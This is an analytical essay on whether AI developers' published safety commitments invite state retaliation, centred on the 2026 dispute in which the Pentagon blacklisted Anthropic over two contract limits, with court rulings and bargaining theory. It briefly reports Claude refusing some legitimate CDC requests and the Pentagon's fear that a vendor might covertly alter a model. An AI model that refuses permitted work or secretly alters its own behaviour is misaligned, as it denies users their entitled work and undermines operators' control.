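# Do Public Safety Commitments Make AI Developers Targets of State Pressure?

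## How a public safety commitment can expose a company to a state

A public safety commitment is a company's published statement of what it will not do, or let others do, with its product on grounds of safety or rights. Developers of artificial intelligence publish many such statements, as makers of phones, email services and encrypted messengers did before them. The statements reassure customers, staff and regulators, but a government can also learn from them which of its demands the company intends to refuse.

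In 2026 a refusal of this sort led to open conflict in the United States. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, blacklisted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the two sides failed to agree on two limits to military use. Two federal courts have since issued opposing rulings on the blacklisting. The conflict raised the question of whether publishing such limits makes a company more exposed to government retaliation, loss of customers, and replacement by rivals.

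### What AI developers promise

A usage policy is the part of a company's contract terms that lists what customers may not do with the product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, bars customers from using its products to design weapons, operate targeting software, or track people without their consent. Anthropic can throttle, suspend or cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It may also write different terms for some government customers if it judges the remaining restrictions adequate. Governments can therefore see from the published policy that they, unlike ordinary customers, can bargain over the limits.

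A safety framework is an AI developer's published set of if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will apply certain safeguards. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of OpenAI, whose framework has a "Critical" level for models that could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until its safeguards meet a matching standard. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. No standardised outside audit checks whether companies comply, and developers can rewrite their frameworks, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

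A red line is a use or action that a company says it will refuse regardless of what it is offered. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes the two that Anthropic held to, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to run weapons on their own, an objection that better models could remove. It called mass surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, which better models would not change.

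Usage policies and red lines can stop a state from using a model as it wants. A safety framework mostly leads a company to delay or withhold a model, so a government has reason to object only if it wants that model sooner or with fewer safeguards. That is probably why disputes with governments have mostly been about how models are used.

### What a state can do to a company

Switching suppliers takes the least legal authority. Like a private customer, a government department can do so for almost any reason, as long as it follows procurement rules. The California court that ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 still left the Pentagon free to end the relationship by lawful means, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. A president or minister also needs no statute or formal procedure to call a company a danger to the country, and customers who depend on the government may then avoid the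 company.

Blacklisting goes further, because it can also keep the company's product out of what other firms sell to the state. The United States does this through a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier could compromise government systems. Two statutes provide for it, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic. Section 3252 is in Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces, and Section 4713 is in Title 41, which covers public contracts. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), Section 3252 requires the secretary to determine in writing that the step is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to notify Congress. Under the law that contains Section 4713, a ban could reach all federal contracts, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Before 2026 the government had reserved the designation for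 companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

A state can use licences and service blocks to limit a company's access to a market. For example, it can restrict exports or order telephone operators to cut off a messaging service. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service attribute the restriction to fear of Chinese access, so it may have been unrelated to the dispute over military use. A government needs a licensing or export law for such measures, but these laws tend to give officials a lot of discretion.

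Compelled assistance is a legal order that makes a company help the state. A company can escape a buyer's pressure by giving up the sale, but it cannot escape an order that way. Shortly before the blacklisting, the administration threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Lawfare reports that the administration apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation. British ministers can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to keep the ability to give the authorities access to data. Prosecution requires the most from a government, which needs an offence, evidence and a court. Governments often enforce compelled assistance through the threat of prosecution, since defying an order can itself be an offence.

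Legal requirements affect a company's ability to challenge a state's action more than they affect how much harm the action does. A company can ask a judge to strike down a designation that lacks a required finding, but it has very few grounds to sue when a ministry quietly buys from someone else.

### Three ways to lose

State retaliation here means a penalty beyond the loss of the disputed deal, imposed either to make the company give way or to warn other suppliers. A government that only declines to buy a product because of its restrictions is not retaliating.

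Firms that sell to the state may drop a blacklisted supplier to protect their own contracts, even if they agree with its limits. Other customers leave because a limit blocks something they want to do, or because they worry that the supplier might one day cut them off too. The same limit can attract customers who approve of it, so the net effect is hard to predict.

Rivals exploit a commitment when they offer the state the same service without the restriction. The company that held out then suffers the consequences while the state still gets what it wanted, which also weakens the company's reason for holding out. This harm depends on a good substitute being available. If every capable supplier kept the same limit, the state would have to accept it, do without the service or compel a supplier.

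### Why a visible promise can help or hurt

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) made the classic argument for committing in public, that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying "not a dollar more" achieves nothing, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total. The seller can see that he would walk away, so $16,000 becomes the most the seller can get.

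A company's reputation can serve the same purpose as the bet. If staff, customers and the press would all notice a retreat and punish it, the company can truthfully tell a government that giving way would do it too much harm. Schelling says this works only if both the original position and the final outcome are public. It works better for a party with many other negotiations to protect, such as an AI developer selling to thousands of customers and several governments. Principles are also easier to defend than numerical limits, so a refusal to take part in mass surveillance holds better than a cap on how many people a customer may watch.

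The timing of a commitment also matters. A threat cannot deter someone who visibly committed before it arrived; the other side could only cause the damage it threatened. By that logic, a usage policy that a company published years before a negotiation should protect it better than a defiant statement it makes after an ultimatum.

Schelling acknowledges an exception in his house example. The buyer wins unless the seller is enraged and refuses to sell "in sheer spite". Refusing is the worst a house seller can do, but a government can also bring a threat from outside the deal, such as a blacklisting, into an ordinary contract negotiation.

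Suppose a contract is worth *V* to a company if it drops a limit. The company sees dropping the limit as a loss of *c* even if nobody finds out, plus a further loss of *A* if it has publicly promised to keep the limit. It gives way when *V* > *c* + *A*. Publishing the promise raises *A*, so the government has to offer more or accept the limit, as Schelling would predict. But if the government can also impose a penalty *P* for refusing, the company gives way when *V* + *P* > *c* + *A*. A high *A* then protects the company against small penalties, but a government determined to win has a reason to use larger ones.

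Whether a state punishes a company for refusing its demands depends on how much the state would lose by accepting the refusal, and publicity increases that loss. Once newspapers report a refusal, a minister who lets it stand looks weak, and other suppliers learn that they can refuse too. Schelling argues that carrying out a threat may be worthwhile even at a loss in the particular case, because it makes the next threat more believable. A state that punishes one company as an example is applying this reasoning to its suppliers. Both sides can end up publicly committed to incompatible positions, and Schelling counted stalemate among the standing risks of this tactic.

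*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can show resolve in a crisis between states. A leader ties his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he backs down, typically making a public threat. He sinks costs by spending resources up front that he loses whatever happens later, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although the ability to do so also makes war more likely. A company that publishes a red line ties its hands, because the commitment has almost no downside until someone challenges it. A company sinks costs when it turns down a lucrative contract or spends heavily on safeguards before anyone asks. If the analogy holds, companies that publish their limits should win more of their disputes but also have more open breaks with the state. The analogy is loose because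 Fearon's model covers disputes between states, while a company faces an opponent that can also write the law.

A promise that is easy to break may not make a company more credible. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, ran experiments on how believable different signals are. Promises with a penalty for breaking them gained credibility only when the penalty was high; a low penalty did no better than none. By that result, a pledge that a company can edit on its website next month with little embarrassment would gain no credibility. One kind of signal, an upfront cost that the sender can recover later by keeping its word, worked even when the cost was low. A company that gives up a government contract and then wins customers because it stood firm is sending a fairly similar signal.

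The case for keeping a refusal private rests on the other side's need to save face. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, modelled a crisis in which both leaders answer to an audience at home. In that model, a private threat is less credible than a public one but can be just as compelling, because the leader who receives it can yield without political damage. Similarly, a procurement official who hears in private that a supplier will not support a certain use can drop the clause without anyone else knowing. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018), a study of more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, found that private statements influenced the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, and that actions influenced it more than either. A superpower judging its rival is in a very different position from a ministry judging a software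 supplier, but the result is some evidence against assuming that the most public refusal is the most convincing.

### Three explanations, and the cases nobody sees

When a state punishes a company that has published a limit and kept to it, three explanations compete.

Under the publicity explanation, the company suffered for making the limit public or for airing the dispute, so a company that quietly refuses the same demand should fare better. Part of the Anthropic record supports this. In March 2026 the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had tied the designation in its own records to Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

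The refusal explanation is that the state pressures a company because it refused a request. If so, companies that refuse privately should suffer as much as those that refuse publicly, and companies that publish limits but waive them on request should be safe. A government can have respectable reasons for this pressure, since an army that relies on a supplier has reason to worry if the supplier might withdraw its product in the middle of an operation.

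The hostility explanation is that officials already disliked the company, perhaps for its politics or earlier fights over regulation, and the limit gave them an opportunity to act against it. In that case, a company they favoured could commit to the same limit just as publicly and keep its contracts.

These causes can work together. For example, prior hostility might decide which of several refusers a government chooses to punish. In the United States, which cause applies also matters legally, because the First Amendment forbids the government to punish a person or company for protected speech. A department may stop buying from a supplier that rejects its terms, but it may not retaliate against the supplier for criticising it in public. A company that suffers because of publicity therefore has a better case in court than one that suffers for the refusal alone, so publishing a limit may increase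 both the risk of punishment and the legal protection against it.

It would be easier to tell the explanations apart with a full list of refusals, but no such list exists. Research on economic sanctions has the same problem. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that successful coercion should mostly end at the threat, because a target that would rather concede than be sanctioned will concede before any sanction is imposed. Data on sanctions over economic and regulatory demands supported this, so counting only imposed sanctions underestimates how often pressure works. Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, faced the reverse problem, since the penalty for backing down is hard to measure when leaders take care to avoid it.

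The gaps in the record are probably worse for companies. A firm that drops a limit under pressure has good reason to keep quiet about it, and so does the official who applied the pressure. If a firm refuses quietly and the state accepts, there is no public trace, and if the firm loses its next contract, the loss looks like ordinary competition. Disclosing a secret order can be a crime. The public mainly hears about refusals that were both publicized and punished, and in some of those cases the publicity came after the punishment, because the company had to fight it in court. If many firms that refused quietly were also punished, a tally of known disputes will make publicity look more dangerous than it is. The tally will also make state pressure look weaker than it is, because it leaves out the firms that gave in. The best check comes from the few quiet cases that surfaced later through unsealed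 court files, leaks or accounts from people who were there.

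## Anthropic's two prohibitions and the Pentagon's sanctions, 2025–26

Anthropic's lawsuits put three months of private emails between the company and the Pentagon on the court record, so this dispute is easier to follow than most. Anthropic had worked for the military for almost two years under the same two limits. The Pentagon formally declared the company a security risk one week after first threatening to do so.

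### Defence work before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic was the first developer to put frontier models, the most capable of their time, on the government's classified networks. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. Much of the military's use of Claude was through other companies. Defence contractors built Claude into their own products, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version made for national security customers, on partners' platforms.

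According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's security agency examined Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic announced a deal to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Throughout, the terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and these limits caused no trouble until the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give them up.

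In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its staff access to commercial models. During those talks, officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". From 4 December, Amodei exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

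On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In an AI strategy issued that day (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wrote that the department must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Because the rule covered all suppliers, an exception for Anthropic would have undercut an order Hegseth had just signed. The same month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Both sides had now committed themselves in public, and Schelling expected stalemates in that situation.

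### What Anthropic refused and what it gave up

The surveillance limit covered mass surveillance of Americans inside the United States. Amodei said that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, and the terms for military users already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and some collection of it. He objected to what AI makes possible with data the government can already get. Under current law, agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and analysts could never piece them all together by hand, but a capable model could do so for the whole population. Amodei also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

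The weapons limit covered systems that select and engage targets with no human involved. It did not cover partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, which Amodei called vital. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical, but objected to running them on today's models. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making such weapons more reliable, and he said the department had not accepted.

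Anthropic gave up nearly everything except its two prohibitions. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary usage policy and permitted, for example, offensive cyber operations. During the negotiations it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on the day of the blacklisting, said that the company supported all lawful national security uses apart from its two exceptions and that, to the best of its knowledge, the exceptions had not affected a single government mission.

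Both limits existed only as written terms. Anthropic handed each model to the department or to a main contractor, and the department and its cloud providers tested it before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring tool cannot block anything. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have heard about it from a contractor or the press, and could then have complained, sued or held back its next model.

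Training is a partial exception, since before delivery a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every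 other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He did not suggest that the model itself was unsafe or insecure.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request." He acknowledged that the department was entitled to choose contractors that shared its vision and offered to help it move to another provider without disrupting military operations.

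President Donald Trump responded about an hour before the deadline, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. On Truth Social, he called Anthropic a radical left, "woke" company and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the changeover. Soon after the deadline, Hegseth accused the company on X of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In the same post, he announced the designation and called the decision final.

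Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." But that day the press published an internal message, written hours after the two posts, in which Amodei called some of the Pentagon's public statements lies. Amodei apologised for the message's tone on 5 March. The same day, the Pentagon announced that the designation was in force, which appeared to end the chance of further talks, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

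### The sanctions and how far each one reached

The government took five separate steps against Anthropic and threatened a sixth.

| Measure | Date (2026) | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's government-wide ban | 27 February | Every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, though agencies such as the Pentagon got six months to phase it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | 27 February | No company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic |
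| Section 3252 designation | 3 March | Anthropic could not supply national security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor |
| Section 4713 designation | 3 March | A similar exclusion under a separate law, covering certain Pentagon purchases |
| Removal order | 5 March | Pentagon offices had 180 days to take Anthropic's products off all systems and networks, and had to write the ban into contracts with defence companies |
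| Defense Production Act | 24 February (threat only) | Anthropic would have had to supply Claude without the two limits |

Hegseth's ban on contractors had the widest commercial reach. A company that sewed army uniforms and used Claude to run its accounts would have had to drop Claude under Hegseth's post, but could have kept it under the letter Anthropic received on 4 March, which covered only national security systems. Anthropic had argued from the start that Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power over what contractors did outside their Pentagon work. It told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the letter's wording supported this reading and left the vast majority of them unaffected. But contractors had faced the broader version for a week, and few companies would want to test a cabinet secretary's legal authority at their own expense.

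The Section 4713 designation rests on a determination that Hegseth made on the same day. In an order reprinted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), an appeals court traced this determination to Anthropic's refusal. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

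Civilian agencies that had not been party to the argument over weapons acted quickly on Trump's post. The same day, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency later issued stop-work orders.

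The threat to use the Defense Production Act seems inconsistent with the designation. Amodei pointed out that the designation labelled the company a security risk, while the threat labelled Claude essential to national security. Section 3252 covers the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system, and an official who really suspected Anthropic of that would have little reason to force it to supply Claude for more military uses. A defender of the Pentagon could argue that losing an essential supplier would do the most damage, but that would justify seeking a guaranteed supply or a replacement, not a designation under Section 3252.

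### Who should decide

Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. They disagree about whether a supplier can become part of military systems while ruling out some lawful uses.

The Pentagon argues that decisions about how to fight a war belong with officials who answer to an elected president and the courts, not with executives who answer to a company's owners. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute also argued in court that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

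As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. An officer cannot wait for a vendor to answer the phone during an operation. Anthropic had presumably meant the offer as flexibility, since it would have let the Pentagon request something the contract ruled out. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had assured the department before the sanctions that the company did not object to that use.

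Claude's presence in other companies' products strengthens the Pentagon's argument. Cancelling the $200 million agreement would have left Claude in software the military bought from other suppliers, so the Pentagon had to extend its measures to those suppliers if it wanted to be rid of Anthropic's conditions.

Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the department. He said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no say in particular operations. On weapons, he argued partly as any manufacturer would when refusing to sell a product for a job it cannot do safely. Anthropic had trained and tested the models and knew how they failed. But the Pentagon also tests models and could reasonably reply that it should judge how much unreliability is acceptable in war.

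The surveillance limit is more vulnerable to Thayer's objection, because Amodei conceded that some of what he wanted to prevent might be legal. Anthropic was using a contract to impose a restriction that Congress had not passed. It argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do, so a promise to stay within the law offered Americans little protection from surveillance. This is a good reason for Congress to act. It is harder to say whether a supplier should fill the gap in the meantime, but contracts routinely restrict buyers more than the law does, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere.

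"Veto" seems too strong a word for terms that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce. Its real leverage was its ability to withhold future models, which mattered a lot because Hegseth's strategy called for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. But a supplier that has signed an "any lawful use" clause can also decline to renew its contract. The obvious protection is to have several suppliers, and Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

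The accountability argument can justify ending the contract, and probably also removing Claude from military systems. It does not explain why the Treasury should stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should drop it for non-military work.

### Earlier friction with the administration

Anthropic and the Trump administration were on poor terms before the GenAI.mil talks, which gives the hostility explanation some support. During the 2024 election Amodei urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord". In January 2025 he described Stargate, a data centre venture that Trump had promoted, as "chaotic", and he opposed the repeal of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

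In spring 2025 Anthropic privately lobbied Congress against a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and in June Amodei attacked it in the *New York Times* as "far too blunt an instrument". Trump officials also resented Anthropic's hiring of people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute; Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI; and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council.

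David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, became Anthropic's most prominent critic. He grouped it with the "doomers" who wanted too much regulation, and saw its hires and its ties to the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy as signs that it would not support Trump's agenda. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it stoked fear to get rules that favoured it. Amodei published a rebuttal that month, and in December he met officials and senators to try to repair relations.

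In the leaked message, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had held to its red lines. He later called the message out of date and said it did not reflect his considered views. The Next Web (2026) also reported that he suggested his refusal to praise Trump publicly or support him financially had contributed to the breakdown.

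Dislike alone cannot explain the sanctions, however, because the same administration signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025, weeks after the fight over state laws. The friction was also partly connected to the limits. By September 2025, Anthropic's usage policy had already caused a conflict with the administration over surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration enforcement agency. The older quarrel probably affected how harshly the government responded more than whether it responded. Presidents do not usually ban a supplier across the whole government over a disagreement about two contract terms, and both Trump's use of "woke" and Hegseth's sneer at "effective altruism", the charitable movement with which critics linked Anthropic, came from the political fight.

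### Mythos and the removal of Claude

Less than six weeks after Trump's post, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Around the same time, the White House budget office was drawing up protocols for agencies to use the model, according to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

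NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Claude weeks earlier, and the National Security Agency is part of the Department of War. A March injunction had by then suspended the government-wide ban, but the Section 4713 designation was still in force. The court noted that the government gave no evidence of why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One likely reason is that Mythos offered something agencies could not easily get elsewhere. If so, a developer's protection against this kind of pressure depends partly on how far ahead its latest model is.

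Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's systems took longer than planned. When the Pentagon announced the designation, US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran through Maven Smart System, a data platform made by Palantir. Amodei offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the changeover took. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that even starting to replace the products in use in Iran would take more than a month. The March injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep Claude, so the replacement work continued.

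Trump's six months ended on 27 August, and the removal order's 180 days on 1 September. On 10 September Michael said the move was about 90% complete and promised to finish it by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said the Maven work had moved months earlier. The administration meanwhile sent mixed signals. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that the Pentagon had restated its position after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Section 4713 designation. In early October Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), carrying a BBC report, confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

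The Pentagon kept using Claude for about seven months after declaring it a danger, part of that time during a war. The delay in removing it suggests that officials considered suddenly losing the model more dangerous than sabotage by the company that made it. It does not prove that they thought Claude was safe, since abruptly removing a tool from live operations carries its own risks.

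## Two courts on what Anthropic was punished for

Anthropic sued the government twice on 9 March 2026, because the Pentagon had used two statutes, and Congress sends disputes under them to different courts. Only the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) may review an exclusion under Section 4713, so Anthropic challenged its exclusion there. It challenged the Section 3252 designation in a federal district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The two courts therefore ruled on different sanctions.

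The statutes also define "supply chain risk" differently. Congress passed Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. Section 4713, from 2018, is worded more broadly.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious additions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
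| Notice to the supplier | No rule in the statute | Before the exclusion, unless an urgent security need justifies delay |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful (25 September 2026) |

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the sanctions challenged in her court, but on 8 April a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the panel's judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested at a May hearing that the unpredictability of AI and a lack of trust in the vendor could justify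 the Pentagon's decision.

### Judge Lin's finding on motive

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation in her court, a company must show that the First Amendment protects what it did, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the response. The government must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have.

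The government argued that the First Amendment does not protect speech connected to a contract negotiation. Lin disagreed, relying on a Supreme Court decision that bargaining over public employees' pay can raise matters of great public concern. She held that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's explanations of its red lines to the Pentagon, both private and public. The government did not dispute that the sanctions would deter an ordinary speaker, so the deciding question in this part of the case was the government's motive.

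Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. The private emails between the two sides had been polite throughout, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, so Lin concluded that "strong-arm" must refer to public pressure. She also relied on the timing of the two posts, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal. She reasoned that announcing a punishment on social media before anyone had made the formal findings made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of the company.

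The formal findings rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He completed it on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that constrained the Pentagon more than the law does, and again when the company claimed a role in approving operations. During the last weeks of talks, he wrote, Anthropic used the negotiations for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he said, its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. By then, in Michael's view, a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become an unacceptable threat to national security.

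Lin took this to mean that publicity was the main reason for the designation. The text only partly supports that reading. Michael's complaints about the terms and the approval role would apply equally to a company that had never spoken to a reporter. But press coverage has no obvious bearing on whether a supplier might sabotage software, and an official's listing it as a reason is direct evidence that it played some part in the decision.

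The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without any public statement. It pointed out that Anthropic had talked about AI safety for years without penalty until it refused the clause. Lin answered that the restrictions had also been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for classified work and praised its product. Nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the press was covering the dispute. The government cited an email in which Michael raised the subject of trust, but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

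Lin also used the government's brief, in which its lawyers wrote that, whatever the contract allowed, the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model to reflect its moral judgments. She treated this as a concession that accepting the clause on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the designation. This is probably the weakest step in her reasoning, because the lawyers wrote the brief months later, and at the time Hegseth had said he would impose the designation if Anthropic did not accept the clause.

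### The talks that continued

The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements if speech had been the problem. Lin thought the continued negotiations strengthened the case for retaliation. Michael and Amodei traded drafts by email until 4 March, apparently close to a deal, while Hegseth and Trump announced penalties in public. Lin reasoned that if the Pentagon found Anthropic's private position acceptable enough to keep drafting, that position had not provoked the penalties. She thought the record plausibly supported the idea that officials would have made a deal quietly once they had punished the company publicly.

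The same emails also fit another account, in which the government used the designation to punish Anthropic for refusing to drop a condition and kept talking in the hope that the penalty would make the company give in. Either way, the emails make it very hard to believe that Michael feared sabotage, because he was offering Anthropic a new contract two days after calling it an unacceptable threat.

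Lin's ruling rested on the statute as well as on motive. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, so a supplier does not become a supply chain risk by openly taking a position on contract terms. The Pentagon had also retreated from its technical case. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

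She also ruled on procedural grounds. Hegseth had said that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who holds a different post. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors, and conceded that no statute authorised it.

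The government had also asked for the more lenient test that courts use when the state acts as an employer or a customer, which gives more weight to its interest in running its own operations. Lin held that blacklisting a company across the government, and with its private business partners, went far beyond what a customer does. She added that Anthropic would win under the lenient test too. At the hearing, she had asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

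Thayer, responding the next day, agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, but objected that she had given the operational risk too little weight. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit centred its ruling on that risk.

### What "manipulate" means

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. All three agreed that the statutory question depended on the phrase "or otherwise manipulate" in Section 4713. According to the extracts in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), Anthropic argued that to manipulate a product means to subvert it deliberately and deceptively. The majority adopted the Pentagon's broader definition, under which manipulating something means moving, arranging, operating or controlling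 it, whatever the motive. Henderson remarked that, in this sense, a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it.

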